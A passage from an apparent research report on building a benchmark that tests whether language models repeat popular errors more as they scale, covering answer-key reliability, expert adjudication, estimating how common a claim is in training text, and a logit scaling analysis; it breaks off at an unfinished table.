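Answer keys can be much less reliable in tests that select for difficulty. One such test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. After release, the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect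 or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

After further checks, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. On a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18% when several reviewers discussed each question, but 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag it. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something crucial that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. A single expert's objection is therefore a reason to recheck an answer, but does not prove it wrong.

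Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then went through all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so not all 1,143 had wrong keys. On questions where the wording or the answer did change, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. However, the experts could consult models' answers while making the repairs, so part of the rise may come from keys being revised towards those answers.

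The answer keys of legal tests sometimes come from popular sources. LawBench, a widely used Chinese legal test, took some of its reference answers from online consultation platforms. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) reports that these included wrong legal conclusions and misread statutes, which legal professionals then corrected line by line. A model that had learned the statute could have lost marks for contradicting one of the wrong answers. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) attributes the poor quality of many legal tests to a failure to involve legal experts. Its example is an Indian dataset whose builders matched the facts of a case to whatever statutes the lawyers had cited, because hiring experts would have cost too much.

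Careful work on clear documents can produce fewer errors. Two experts checked a tenth of the items in *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a test of reading financial reports, and corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another.

### A procedure for deciding

The researchers should rank the sources in each field before they look at any items. Otherwise, they might choose whichever document makes the better test question. A ranking for some of the fields covered so far could look like this:

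| Field | Authoritative sources, highest first | Sources that cannot settle an item |
|---|---|---|
| Indian contract law | Constitution, statute as amended, regulations; the latest Supreme Court ruling decides what they mean | Commentaries, and official pages that show an old version |
| US prescription drugs | Current approved label for the named product | Pharmacy leaflets and hospital web pages |
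| Technical standards | Normative text of the named edition, with verified technical corrections; then its informative text | Guides for programmers |
| US tax | Tax code, then regulations; court decisions interpret both | Plain-language guides, even official ones, because of "simplexity" |

The experts should decide which answer was correct in the item's jurisdiction on the item's date. If the law changes later, the item becomes outdated, but the verdict remains correct for that date.

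Two experts then work separately. Each gets the question, the relevant official documents and the saved popular pages, and writes an answer before seeing the proposed key. They should not see any model's answers or how many pages support each side, since either could sway them. The experts for *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test for recruitment software, saw a model's suggestions as they worked. That may save time, but it would be a poor choice for a test of whether models repeat popular errors.

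Experts can also believe popular errors. A pharmacist may have learned that no tetracycline can be taken with milk, and an economist may have learned the money multiplier from a textbook. So each expert should quote the passage that supports their answer. If no passage does, the text does not settle the question.

When the two disagree, they should first exchange their evidence, in case one has found a document that the other missed. A third, more senior expert then decides any remaining disputes. *EHR-Bench* similarly had a senior reviewer resolve disagreements between two independent judgements.

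The researchers should report how often the first two experts agreed before any discussion. A raw percentage can mislead, because two people who nearly always give the same verdict will often agree by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the proportion of items on which they agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose two experts agree on 90% of items, and each sides with the authoritative text 85% of the time and gives one other verdict for the rest. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or 0.61. For comparison, the two experts in *Recognition Is Not Grounding* had kappas between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the task.

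Finally, the experts need more than two verdicts to choose from:

| Verdict | Example | What to do with the item |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative text right | NIST's current guideline forbids routine password changes | Use it as a contradiction, if a count confirms that most pages give the other answer |
| Popular source right | A blog describes India's 2018 amendment correctly, while an official page still shows the old section | Correct the key and keep the item |
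| Both defensible | "Are email addresses case sensitive?" | Reword it to specify the standard or common practice, or drop it |
| Unsettled | Courts have given conflicting rulings on a point and none clearly prevails | Leave it out of the score and record what would settle it |

"Both defensible" usually means that the question is faulty, while "unsettled" means that the field has no agreed answer yet. Zhai and colleagues provide a useful model for handling unsettled questions. They published their 689 uncertain questions separately, noting for each one the source of the uncertainty and the kind of expert who could resolve it.

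Sometimes better wording will not help. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), a test of how later courts treat earlier cases, has separate labels for a court that "criticized" a case and one that "disagreed with" it. The paper acknowledges that a lawyer might not consider one label wrong when the answer key gives the other. A test of popular error should avoid distinctions this fine, because a wrong answer would be weak evidence of where the model learned it.

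### Authority is not truth

Official documents can be wrong. A test that always counts the official answer as correct may reward models for agreeing with institutions rather than for answering correctly. This objection is much stronger in some fields than in others.

In law and technical standards, the text usually makes the answer true. A German tenant can object by email to the termination of a lease because the Civil Code allows it, and no experiment could show otherwise. But a drug label or a central bank's article describes something that exists independently of the document. The description can be mistaken or lag behind the evidence, as with the cold remedy phenylephrine.

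The best reply is to decide whether an item asks what the text says or what is so, and to word it accordingly:

| Subject | What the text says | What is so |
|---|---|---|
| Doxycycline | Does the US label for Doryx allow a patient to take it with milk? | How much does milk reduce the absorption of doxycycline? |
| Passwords | Does NIST's guideline forbid routine changes? | Do routine changes make accounts safer? |
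| Money | What does the Bank of England's 2014 article say limits bank lending? | What limits bank lending? |

The experts can answer the questions in the middle column just by reading the document. For those in the right column, they have to weigh studies or arguments, and the document is only one piece of evidence, so more of those items will probably end up as "unsettled".

When a question asks about the facts but its answer key comes from the document, a model can lose marks for an answer based on newer evidence, as with phenylephrine. If larger models are more likely to use that evidence, scores would fall as model size increased, and a researcher could mistake the drop for a growing tendency to repeat popular errors.

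Users rarely name a document when they ask a question, so a test should include questions that name one and questions that don't, and score them separately. For legal tests, Liao similarly recommends reporting how often a model gives the right answer, how often it cites the governing provision, and how often it does both.

Including items on which the popular source is right can also help answer the objection. A model that automatically sides with official sources would do well on the contradictions but badly on these items. Without them, the test could not distinguish that habit from knowledge.

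### Why models cannot replace the experts

The easiest way to check an answer key would be to ask several models and accept the majority's answer. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on yes-or-no questions with five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered each question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The paper tried five ways of combining these votes, and none was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

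Voting works when voters make different mistakes, because the mistakes then cancel out. These models tended to make the same ones. When several of them missed a question in a set of mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Models even agreed more often than they would by chance when they had to pick A, B, C or D after a string of random characters, where no answer is correct. Some of their agreement therefore doesn't depend on knowledge, and may come from a shared preference for certain letters.

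One of the five methods, called Surprisingly Popular, seems ideal for finding popular errors. Each voter answers the question and predicts how others will answer. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% of voters wrongly say yes and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, but only 80% vote "yes". "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, so the method correctly picks "no".

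The method requires a minority who know the truth and can predict the majority's mistake, and the models rarely provided one. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of what the method recommended would have been right 80% of the time. That set is small, and its builders had selected questions that models get wrong, so the result may exaggerate the problem. On the other question sets, the opposite answer was right about as often as chance, so the method didn't help there either.

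Models can also give too much weight to credentials. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, stating that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was right. On one set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 54.3% without the line. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. The model also became more confident when the physician endorsed the wrong answer.

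Most of the 11 models showed a similar pattern, but some that had scored close to chance did better with a wrong endorsement than with none. The models had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current ones may be harder to mislead. The result still matters for adjudication, because a prompt to compare "the FDA label" with "a health blog" shows the model which source ranks higher. If the test's author had misread the label, the model might approve the mistake because it was attributed to the FDA label. The faulty register in the study of internet standards had a similar effect.

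The test is meant to find out whether models have absorbed popular errors. If a model with the same errors wrote the answer key, those errors would be marked as correct and nobody would notice. This risk remains even though a very capable model may well read a statute more carefully than a hurried expert.

Models are more useful for deciding what to check first, although most of their objections may be mistaken. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) had a model with web search check 998 cybersecurity questions on which most models had rejected the answer key. The key was right on 653 and wrong on 238, and most of the others remained uncertain. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarly texts, human experts reviewed 462 questions that models had flagged in an early run, and corrected 112. In both cases, about 24% of the flagged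 questions had a confirmed fault, so deleting them all would have removed mostly good questions.

Objections can be more reliable where the answer is a calculation. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit of a medical calculation test flagged 279 of 1,047 answers as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed, though seven is too few to establish an accuracy rate.

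Deleting flagged items would be even more harmful in a test of popular error. If most models have learned a popular error, their answers will contradict a correct key, so the flagged items will include the ones the researchers were looking for. If the key itself contains the popular error, the models' answers will match it and nobody will flag the item. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of reading long documents, has a related limitation. It checked only questions that one system had answered confidently but got wrong according to the key, so the error rate among the rest is unknown.

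Experts should therefore check every item if the budget allows. If it doesn't, they should check all the flagged items and a random sample of the others. That sample needs to be fairly large. The medical audit found no faults in a random sample of 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model had answered correctly. Even if the auditor made no mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty questions extends to about 5%, so as many as 70 of the 1,448 could have bad keys.

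## How can the prevalence of a claim be measured?

A researcher can measure how common a claim is by searching a model's training text for documents that address it, classifying a sample of them, and calculating what share give each answer. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) did this for twelve disputed medical claims and found that only three had majority support in Dolma, a large open collection of training text.

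### From an impression to a number

The handful of health sites that advise against taking doxycycline with milk cannot show which answer is more common among the billions of documents in a training collection. An estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose a training collection that is open to search.
2. Search for words that both answers would use, such as "doxycycline" near "milk" or "dairy". A search for "avoid milk" would find the popular answer and miss the authoritative one.
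3. Draw a random sample of the matching documents.
4. Classify each document as giving the authoritative answer, the popular answer or neither.
5. Calculate the support share, q, from the documents that take a side.

The sample often needs to be larger than one might expect, because many documents take no side. Suppose a researcher reads 100 documents, of which 60 take no side, 16 give the authoritative answer and 24 give the popular one. Then q is 16/40, or 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.55, so the popular answer might not be the majority view. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would require about 370 documents that take a side, or about 925 in total.

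### Tools for searching training text

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) describe WIMBD, a tool they used to count and search text in ten training collections. It can find every document containing two given words, which suits step 2. Jia and colleagues used it, but its index of one collection, RedPajama, became inaccessible during their study. It is unclear whether the public search service still works. The WIMBD code was still available in June 2026, so researchers can run the counts on their own copy of a collection.

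The tool introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024) is a safer choice for now. In June 2026, the guide to its public query service, *API Endpoint*, listed Dolma, C4, RedPajama, The Pile and the training text of several OLMo 2 models. A user can search for one phrase within a set distance of another and retrieve the matching documents. The tool's counts are a poor substitute for q, however, because it counts every occurrence, so a page that repeats a phrase ten times adds ten to the total. Also, when a phrase in a combined search has more than 50,000 matches, the tool estimates the count from a random subset, which can produce a false zero.

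*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the size of the index to 44% of the size of the text, compared with about twice the size of the text for WIMBD and about six times for the original infini-gram. This allowed the team to index 46 terabytes, including three months of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for language models. By July 2026, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* listed seven monthly crawls. The service accepts only one exact, case-sensitive phrase at a time, so a researcher would have to retrieve pages that mention "doxycycline" and then pick out the ones about milk.

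Ai2's OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead. It highlights passages in the answer that match training documents, and Ai2 reported that for OLMo 2 32B it searches all 3.2 billion of them. In November 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Ai2 as saying that OLMoTrace also works with Olmo 3. The tool could help find where a wrong answer came from, but it only finds text that matches what the model wrote, so it cannot show how many documents give the other answer.

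### Twelve disputed medical claims

Jia and colleagues reduced each claim to two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and used WIMBD to find documents containing both. The two words often appeared in unrelated parts of a page. The researchers therefore scanned the documents for up to 100 in which the words were within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o labelled each of these as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown. They then calculated

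R = n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

N₊ = n₊ / (n₊ + n₋ + n₀) × ρ × N

where n₊, n₋ and n₀ are the numbers of supporting, opposing and unknown documents, ρ is the fraction of scanned documents in which the keywords were close together, and N is the number of documents containing both. R is the share of documents that support the claim, out of those that take a side, and N₊ is the estimated number of supporting documents in the whole collection.

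As an invented example, suppose 50,000 documents contain both keywords, and a scan of 400 of them finds the keywords close together in 100, so ρ is 0.25. If 24 of those 100 support the claim, 36 oppose it and 40 are unknown, R is 24/60, or 40%, and N₊ is 0.24 × 0.25 × 50,000, or 3,000.

R counts support for the disputed claim, so it runs in the opposite direction to the support share used elsewhere in this report: q = 1 − R. The table gives R for each collection and N₊ for Dolma. (Gerson therapy is a diet promoted as a cancer treatment, and MMS is a bleach solution sold as a cure.)

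| Subject of the claim | R in Dolma | R in C4 | R in RedPajama | Supporting documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% | 330 |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 75% | 56% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy and cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant and breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% | 1,800 |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 44% | 25% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin and COVID | 30% | – | 35% | 27,000 |
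| Masks and oxygenation | 29% | 0% | 33% | 390 |
| Chelation and autism | 23% | 44% | 24% | 990 |
| Chelation and cancer | 20% | 19% | 0% | 780 |
| 5G and COVID | 13% | – | 4% | 7,000 |
| MMS and autism | 6% | 58% | 5% | 120 |
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% | 330 |

The claim about vaccines and autism has by far the most supporting documents in Dolma, but more than twice as many oppose it, so q is 0.69. A model that matches these frequencies would usually answer correctly. A test builder who chose familiar myths could therefore end up mostly with ones that most documents already oppose.

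Some documents also contradict true claims. Of the Dolma documents that supported or contradicted the statement that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles, 17% contradicted it, because of anecdotes about personal experience. Control items may therefore have a lower q than expected.

### Whether the models repeated the claims

The researchers asked four general models about each claim in two ways. They used a direct question, such as "Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?", and a question that presupposed the claim, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" One of the researchers then classified the answers by hand.

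| Type of question | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presupposing | 54% | 13% | 31% |

With twelve claims and four models, this is the difference between about 5 and 15 supportive answers out of 48. Models with extra medical training supported the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed them. The training text was the same for both types of question, so wording alone can change the error rate a lot. A test has to keep the wording equally neutral across items, or differences in wording could hide the effect of q.

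Three of the four general models had a searchable collection: OLMo Instruct had Dolma, Flan-T5 had C4, and Alpaca had RedPajama. None of the three denied the claim about fluoride or the one about magnet therapy, the two claims with the highest supporting shares across the collections. Alpaca's match is inexact because Alpaca is based on LLaMA, and RedPajama is a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training text.

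The share of supporting documents also tracked the models' errors better than the number of supporting documents did. Jia and colleagues scored each answer 0 for denying the claim, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support, and added the scores for the two questions. These totals had a correlation of 0.28 with the share and −0.20 with the number. Both correlations are weak. With twelve claims, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.28, positive or negative, more than a third of the time.

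Splitting the claims into two halves gave similar results. With the claims split by supporting share, Alpaca averaged 0.5 points on the lower half and 1.5 on the upper, while OLMo averaged 0.33 and 0.67. With a split by number of documents, Alpaca averaged 1.33 on the lower half and 0.67 on the upper, while OLMo averaged 0.5 on both. This is a tentative reason to prefer q to raw document counts in ElephantBench's analysis, and a study with a few hundred claims could test it properly.

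There is better evidence that classifying the documents is worthwhile. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether models understood medical abbreviations, and counted documents containing both an abbreviation and its meaning. Some of these documents were irrelevant, since a page that mentions cancer might use "CA" for California. The researchers used GPT-4o to check a sample for relevance and adjusted the counts accordingly. The adjusted counts correlated with accuracy at 0.56 to 0.72, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the raw counts, and the adjustment raised the correlation for every combination of model and collection.

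### Fame is not prevalence

People can easily confuse how often a claim is asserted with how famous its subject is. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied fame, using Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of each option in PopMCQ, a test of 12,210 multiple-choice questions. In one question, the correct answer was Marie de' Medici, but the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the more famous Marguerite of Valois.

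Each question comes in six versions with different wrong options. In the baseline version, the wrong options are picked at random. In the "popular trap" version, all three wrong options are more famous than the correct answer. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most famous options 50% of the time in the baseline and 66% of the time in the trap.

The 66% figure is less striking than it looks because the two most famous options in the trap version are always wrong, so a model that got many questions wrong for any reason would often choose them. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy was almost the same in both versions, at 31.2% and 31.1%, and Llama-3-8B's rose slightly in the trap version, from 44.9% to 45.5%. Famous wrong options do seem to mislead some stronger models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% in the trap version and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell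 from 62.8% to 55.4%.

A further check used only questions that a model had already answered correctly without any options. Five models together got 52% of these right in the trap version, so not knowing the answer cannot explain all the errors. The researchers do not report the models' scores on the same questions in the baseline version, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from fame.

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the bias persists as models grow. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy in the trap rose from 37.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 57.8% at 32 billion, while the correlation between being right and the fame of the chosen option changed little, from −0.895 to −0.845. The rise in accuracy is more informative than the correlation, which would be strongly negative for almost any model because the correct option in the trap is always the least famous.

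Page views are a reasonable guide to how familiar a name is to a model. Their average correlation with the probability that models gave to the names was 0.70. They are no guide to q, because a wrong option can be famous even if no page gives it as the answer. And the answers to a yes-or-no item, such as whether a patient may take Doryx with milk, have no page views. If the answers to an item are names, the test builder should record their fame separately from q.

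### What can bias the estimate

Suppose a search finds 100 pages that appear to take a side, 30 for the authoritative answer and 70 for the popular one, so the first estimate of q is 0.30. Each row of this table changes one thing about those pages:

| Problem | Invented example | Corrected q |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 40 of the popular pages are copies of one article, which should count once | 30/61 = 0.49 |
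| Quality filter | The developer's filter removed 35 popular pages and 5 authoritative ones | 25/60 = 0.42 |
| Reweighted sources | 10 of the popular pages come from an encyclopedia that the developer used three times over | 30/120 = 0.25 |
| Refutations | 15 of the "popular" pages repeat the claim in order to correct it | 45/100 = 0.45 |

*Duplicates* are very common. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in The Pile and about half of those in RedPajama had an exact copy in the same collection. C4 has no exact copies, but it has clusters of near-identical pages made from templates. Counting copies only once may be a mistake, because a model trained on 40 copies is trained on the claim 40 times. Jia and colleagues suggest that counts of unique documents might predict performance better, but they did not test this. Until someone does, it would be sensible to report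 q both with every copy counted and with duplicates counted once.

*Quality filters* can bias the measurement if a researcher searches a raw web crawl instead of the text that the developer kept, and the direction of the bias depends on which pages the filter rejects. In Dolma, the documents supporting the disputed medical claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. A filter that favoured academic writing would probably remove more of these than of the pages opposing the claims, so q would be higher in the training text than on the web.

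*Reweighting* is easier to correct for if the developer has published how often each source was repeated in training. The researcher can then multiply each document's count by the number of times it appeared. Some of the duplicates in the Pile are there because its builders deliberately included certain sources more than once. A search of the finished collection already counts those repeats, so applying the multiplier would count them twice.

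*Refutations* make simple phrase counts unreliable. An article headed "Do vaccines cause autism?" may contain the popular claim several times and reject it in the last paragraph. Classifying whole documents helps, but the classifier will make mistakes too. If it mislabels a fraction e of documents in each direction, the measured share is

q′ = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

With an error rate e of 10%, a true q of 0.05 would be measured as q′ = 0.14, and a true q of 0.2 as q′ = 0.26. Labelling mistakes move every estimate towards 0.5, so the most one-sided popular errors look less one-sided than they are. If people also label a few hundred of the documents, the researcher can estimate e and correct for it with q = (q′ − e)/(1 − 2e). The correction assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, which may not hold if the classifier often mislabels refutations as support. Jia and colleagues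 do not report how accurate GPT-4o's labels were.

Documents with no clear position can also distort the result. Jia and colleagues read some of the documents labelled unknown and found mostly low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms. Many of the pages were near-copies of each other. Leaving these out of q is reasonable, but a model still trains on them, and they may strengthen the association between "fluoride" and "cancer" even though they contain no claim.

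### When the training text is secret

Developers of the most capable models do not publish their training text, so a researcher has to estimate q from a public collection. The medical study gives some idea of how well this works. R differed between Dolma and RedPajama by 12 percentage points or less on eleven of the twelve claims and by 20 points on the other, but the two collections draw on similar web sources. C4, which is smaller and older, differed from Dolma by as much as 52 points, on the claim about MMS and autism. That figure is based on an estimated 8 supporting documents in C4, so much of the gap could be chance.

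The age of a text collection matters as well as its size. C4 predates the pandemic and has no documents about COVID, and most of its pages that mention both masks and oxygen are about things like spa treatments. If a law has been amended or a drug label revised, counts from an old collection would overstate how common the superseded answer is. The monthly crawls in infini-gram mini could help, because a researcher can choose one from close to the date when the developer collected the training text.

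Researchers can measure prevalence more reliably by starting with models whose training text is public. They can use infini-gram to search the Pile, which was used to train all eight sizes of Pythia, and the training text of OLMo 2. Ai2 added another option on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained with a consistent recipe. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so for now a study could either measure q accurately for small models or test the largest models with an approximate q.

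## How can a test show whether scale favours prevalence or correctness?

A test can distinguish a preference for prevalence from a preference for correctness by comparing how often each model gives the authoritative answer with how often documents give it. The questions must include some on which most documents are wrong and some on which most are right. If larger models exceed the documents' rate by a wider margin than smaller models do on both kinds of question, scale favours correctness. None of the studies discussed so far has done this. The following illustrative design combines methods that researchers have used separately. Its figures are invented unless a source is named.

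### A line for each model size

For each item, let s be the probability that a model gives the authoritative answer, divided by the total probability of that answer and all the popular variants. Krestnikov used the same kind of share for mathematics solutions. The researcher then fits this equation separately for each model size:

logit(s) = a + b logit(q)

Here logit(x) is log(x / (1 − x)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The equation is easier to read when written as odds:

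s / (1 − s) = eᵃ × (q / (1 − q))ᵇ

When q is 0.2, the odds among the documents are 1 to 4. Setting b to 2 squares the odds, giving 1 to 16, so s is 1/17, or 0.06. Setting a to 2 and b to 1 multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, giving 7.4 to 4 and an s of 0.65.

| Pattern | a | b | s when q = 0.2 | s when q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Frequency matching | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
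| Amplifying the majority | 0 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Following correctness | 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

If a is above 0, the model favours the authoritative answer more than that answer's share of the documents would predict. If b is above 1, the model exaggerates the lead of whichever answer is more common.

A small model that guesses has an s of 0.50 on items where q is 0.2. If a larger model has learned exactly how common each answer is, its s is 0.20. This drop is inverse scaling, even though the larger model doesn't exaggerate the majority view. In the equation, b rises from 0 to 1 and a stays at 0.

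It also helps to calculate the support share at which a model gives the two sides equal probability. This break-even share is the q for which logit(q) = −a/b. When a is 2 and b is 1, the share is 0.12, so the model favours the authoritative answer if more than 12% of the documents support it. When a is 0, it is 0.5.

Some of the results in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* can be fitted this way. When correct solutions made up 50%, 33.3% and 20% of the training text and the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1% of the probability. The best-fitting line has a = 0.24, b = 0.59 and a break-even share of 0.40, which is a mild preference for correctness, estimated from only three points. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, which is closer to most popular errors, correct solutions got 48.8% of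 the probability at q = 0.5, so a is about −0.05.

### What control items add

A test made up only of contradictions cannot estimate both a and b. Suppose q is near 0.2 for every item and a model's s is 0.06. This result fits a = 0 and b = 2, but it also fits a = −1.39 and b = 1. On items where q is 0.8, the first pair predicts an s of 0.94 and the second predicts 0.50, so a test that includes such items as controls can distinguish the two pairs.

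Controls also reveal when a model succeeds without knowing the subject. An s of 0.65 on contradictions could come from a model that knows the subject or from one that picks the more official-sounding option 65% of the time, whatever the facts. The second model would do no better on the controls.

A control should come from the same document as its contradiction if possible, and a similar number of pages should discuss it. Otherwise, the controls may be easier because their subjects are better known. Each control also needs a plausible wrong answer. If 40 sampled pages give the authoritative answer and none contradicts it, q is 1 and its logit is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a page to each count, which makes q 40.5/41, or 0.99.

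The test also needs to balance "yes" and "no" as correct answers. In the earlier pair of questions about NIST's password guideline, the answer to the contradiction is "no" and the answer to the control is "yes". A model that habitually answers "no" would appear to have resisted the popular error. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on Ai2's open models, describes a related problem with yes-or-no tests. The developers dropped some of them because models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

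Researchers can correct for a model's bias towards "no" by asking each question in both directions. For example, they could ask whether the guideline lets a service require changes every 90 days, and also whether it forbids this. This bias raises the log-odds of the correct answer in one version and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so it disappears from the average.

Finally, the test needs items with intermediate values of q. If the items clustered only at 0.2 and 0.95, a researcher could fit a line but could not check whether the relationship is linear.

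### Errors in the measured support share

Researchers looking for popular errors will choose items with a low measured q. Some of these items will have a low measured q only because the sample happened to include too many wrong documents. Their true q is higher, so a model that matches frequencies will give the correct answer more often than the measured q predicts, and will seem to favour it.

This is an example of regression to the mean, which has caused similar trouble in psychology. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) criticises studies of unconscious learning that select people who score no better than chance on a test of awareness. In one experiment, 14 of 40 participants met this criterion on the first half of the test. On the second half, nine did better and only two did worse, so some had probably been unlucky the first time.

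Suppose the typical candidate item has a true q of 0.8, because most pages are right, and noise accounts for a fifth of the variation in measured logit(q). A frequency-matching model would then give these results:

| Measured q | Typical true q, which is also the model's s |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 |

A line fitted to the measured values has an a of 0.28 and a b of 0.8, instead of 0 and 1. The noise has flattened the slope and created an apparent preference for correctness. If the researcher had used only the items measured at 0.20 and assumed that b was 1, the estimate of a would have been 0.55.

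To avoid the selection problem, Shanks recommends using one measurement to choose cases and an independent one to analyse them. Here, the researcher could randomly split each item's documents in half, choose items using the first half and estimate q from the second. Splitting the documents does not correct errors that affect both halves, such as when a classifier often labels refutations as support.

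The second estimate of q will still be noisy, so b will still be too low. In a simple linear regression, noise multiplies the slope by

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the noise)

Researchers can correct the measured slope by dividing it by this factor, a method called regression calibration. Nab and Groenwold (2021) tested it on simulated data in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. Its median bias was 0.8%, compared with −19.0% for another method. The factor is only approximate for logistic regression, which researchers would need to fit the line to individual right and wrong answers. The correction also makes the result less certain. In a medical example, it raised an estimate from 1.18 to 2.04 but widened the 95% confidence interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

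*Reflection on modern methods* describes how to estimate the factor by repeating the measurement on a subsample. Reading more documents reduces the noise itself. If the true values of logit(q) have a standard deviation of 1.5, noise accounts for about 22% of the variation for items near q = 0.2 when 10 documents per item take a side, and about 6% when 40 do.

### Models that differ only in size

The eight Pythia models are a good starting point because they share the same searchable training text. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that all sizes were trained on that text in the same order, and that each has 154 public checkpoints. A test on Chinese statutes could use the five models introduced in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), which have 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 30 billion tokens, but models that small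 may have learned very little law.

Models in many other families differ in more than size. According to *Pythia* (2023), the GPT-Neo models differ in their code, their data and the way they split text into tokens, but researchers often treat them as a consistent set. These differences weaken TruthfulQA's comparison of GPT-J with the smallest GPT-Neo.

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a bigger difference in the amount of training data. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and the 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion. It also used distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. A distilled model could reproduce its teacher's probabilities perfectly even if they don't match the documents.

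Models that are too small can also distort a trend. Smith and colleagues found that recall of real references improved with size at a similar rate in three model families but about 60% faster in Qwen3. They attribute the difference partly to the smallest Qwen3 model, which could recall almost nothing and so made the improvement look faster. A researcher could leave out models that do no better than guessing on the control items, but should report the omission.

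### Base models and assistants

Post-training can hide what a base model learned from its training text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' answers strayed from a target distribution, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average distance was greater for assistants than for their base models, by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. For comparison, the distance between a 20/80 split and a 5/95 split is 0.15. The base models were also unreliable, and all of them failed on targets with five options.

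If post-training doubles the log-odds of every answer, a base model with an a of 0.3 and a b of 1 becomes an assistant with an a of 0.6 and a b of 2. The assistant seems to favour both correctness and the majority more strongly, but its break-even share is still 0.43. The break-even share is therefore better than a or b alone for comparing a base model with its assistant.

The change may be less regular than that. In the one-word answers that Parikh collected, the answer the models gave most often was the most frequent word in only 14 of 96 categories, so assistants can concentrate on an answer that is not the most common one in text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that assistants' confidence matched their accuracy less well than that of base models. Results for the base model and the assistant should therefore be plotted as separate lines.

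### Not knowing the text and not following it

A model that gives the popular answer may never have learned the authoritative one. Or it may have learned both and given the popular one anyway. Three prompts for each item can help separate these explanations:

| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
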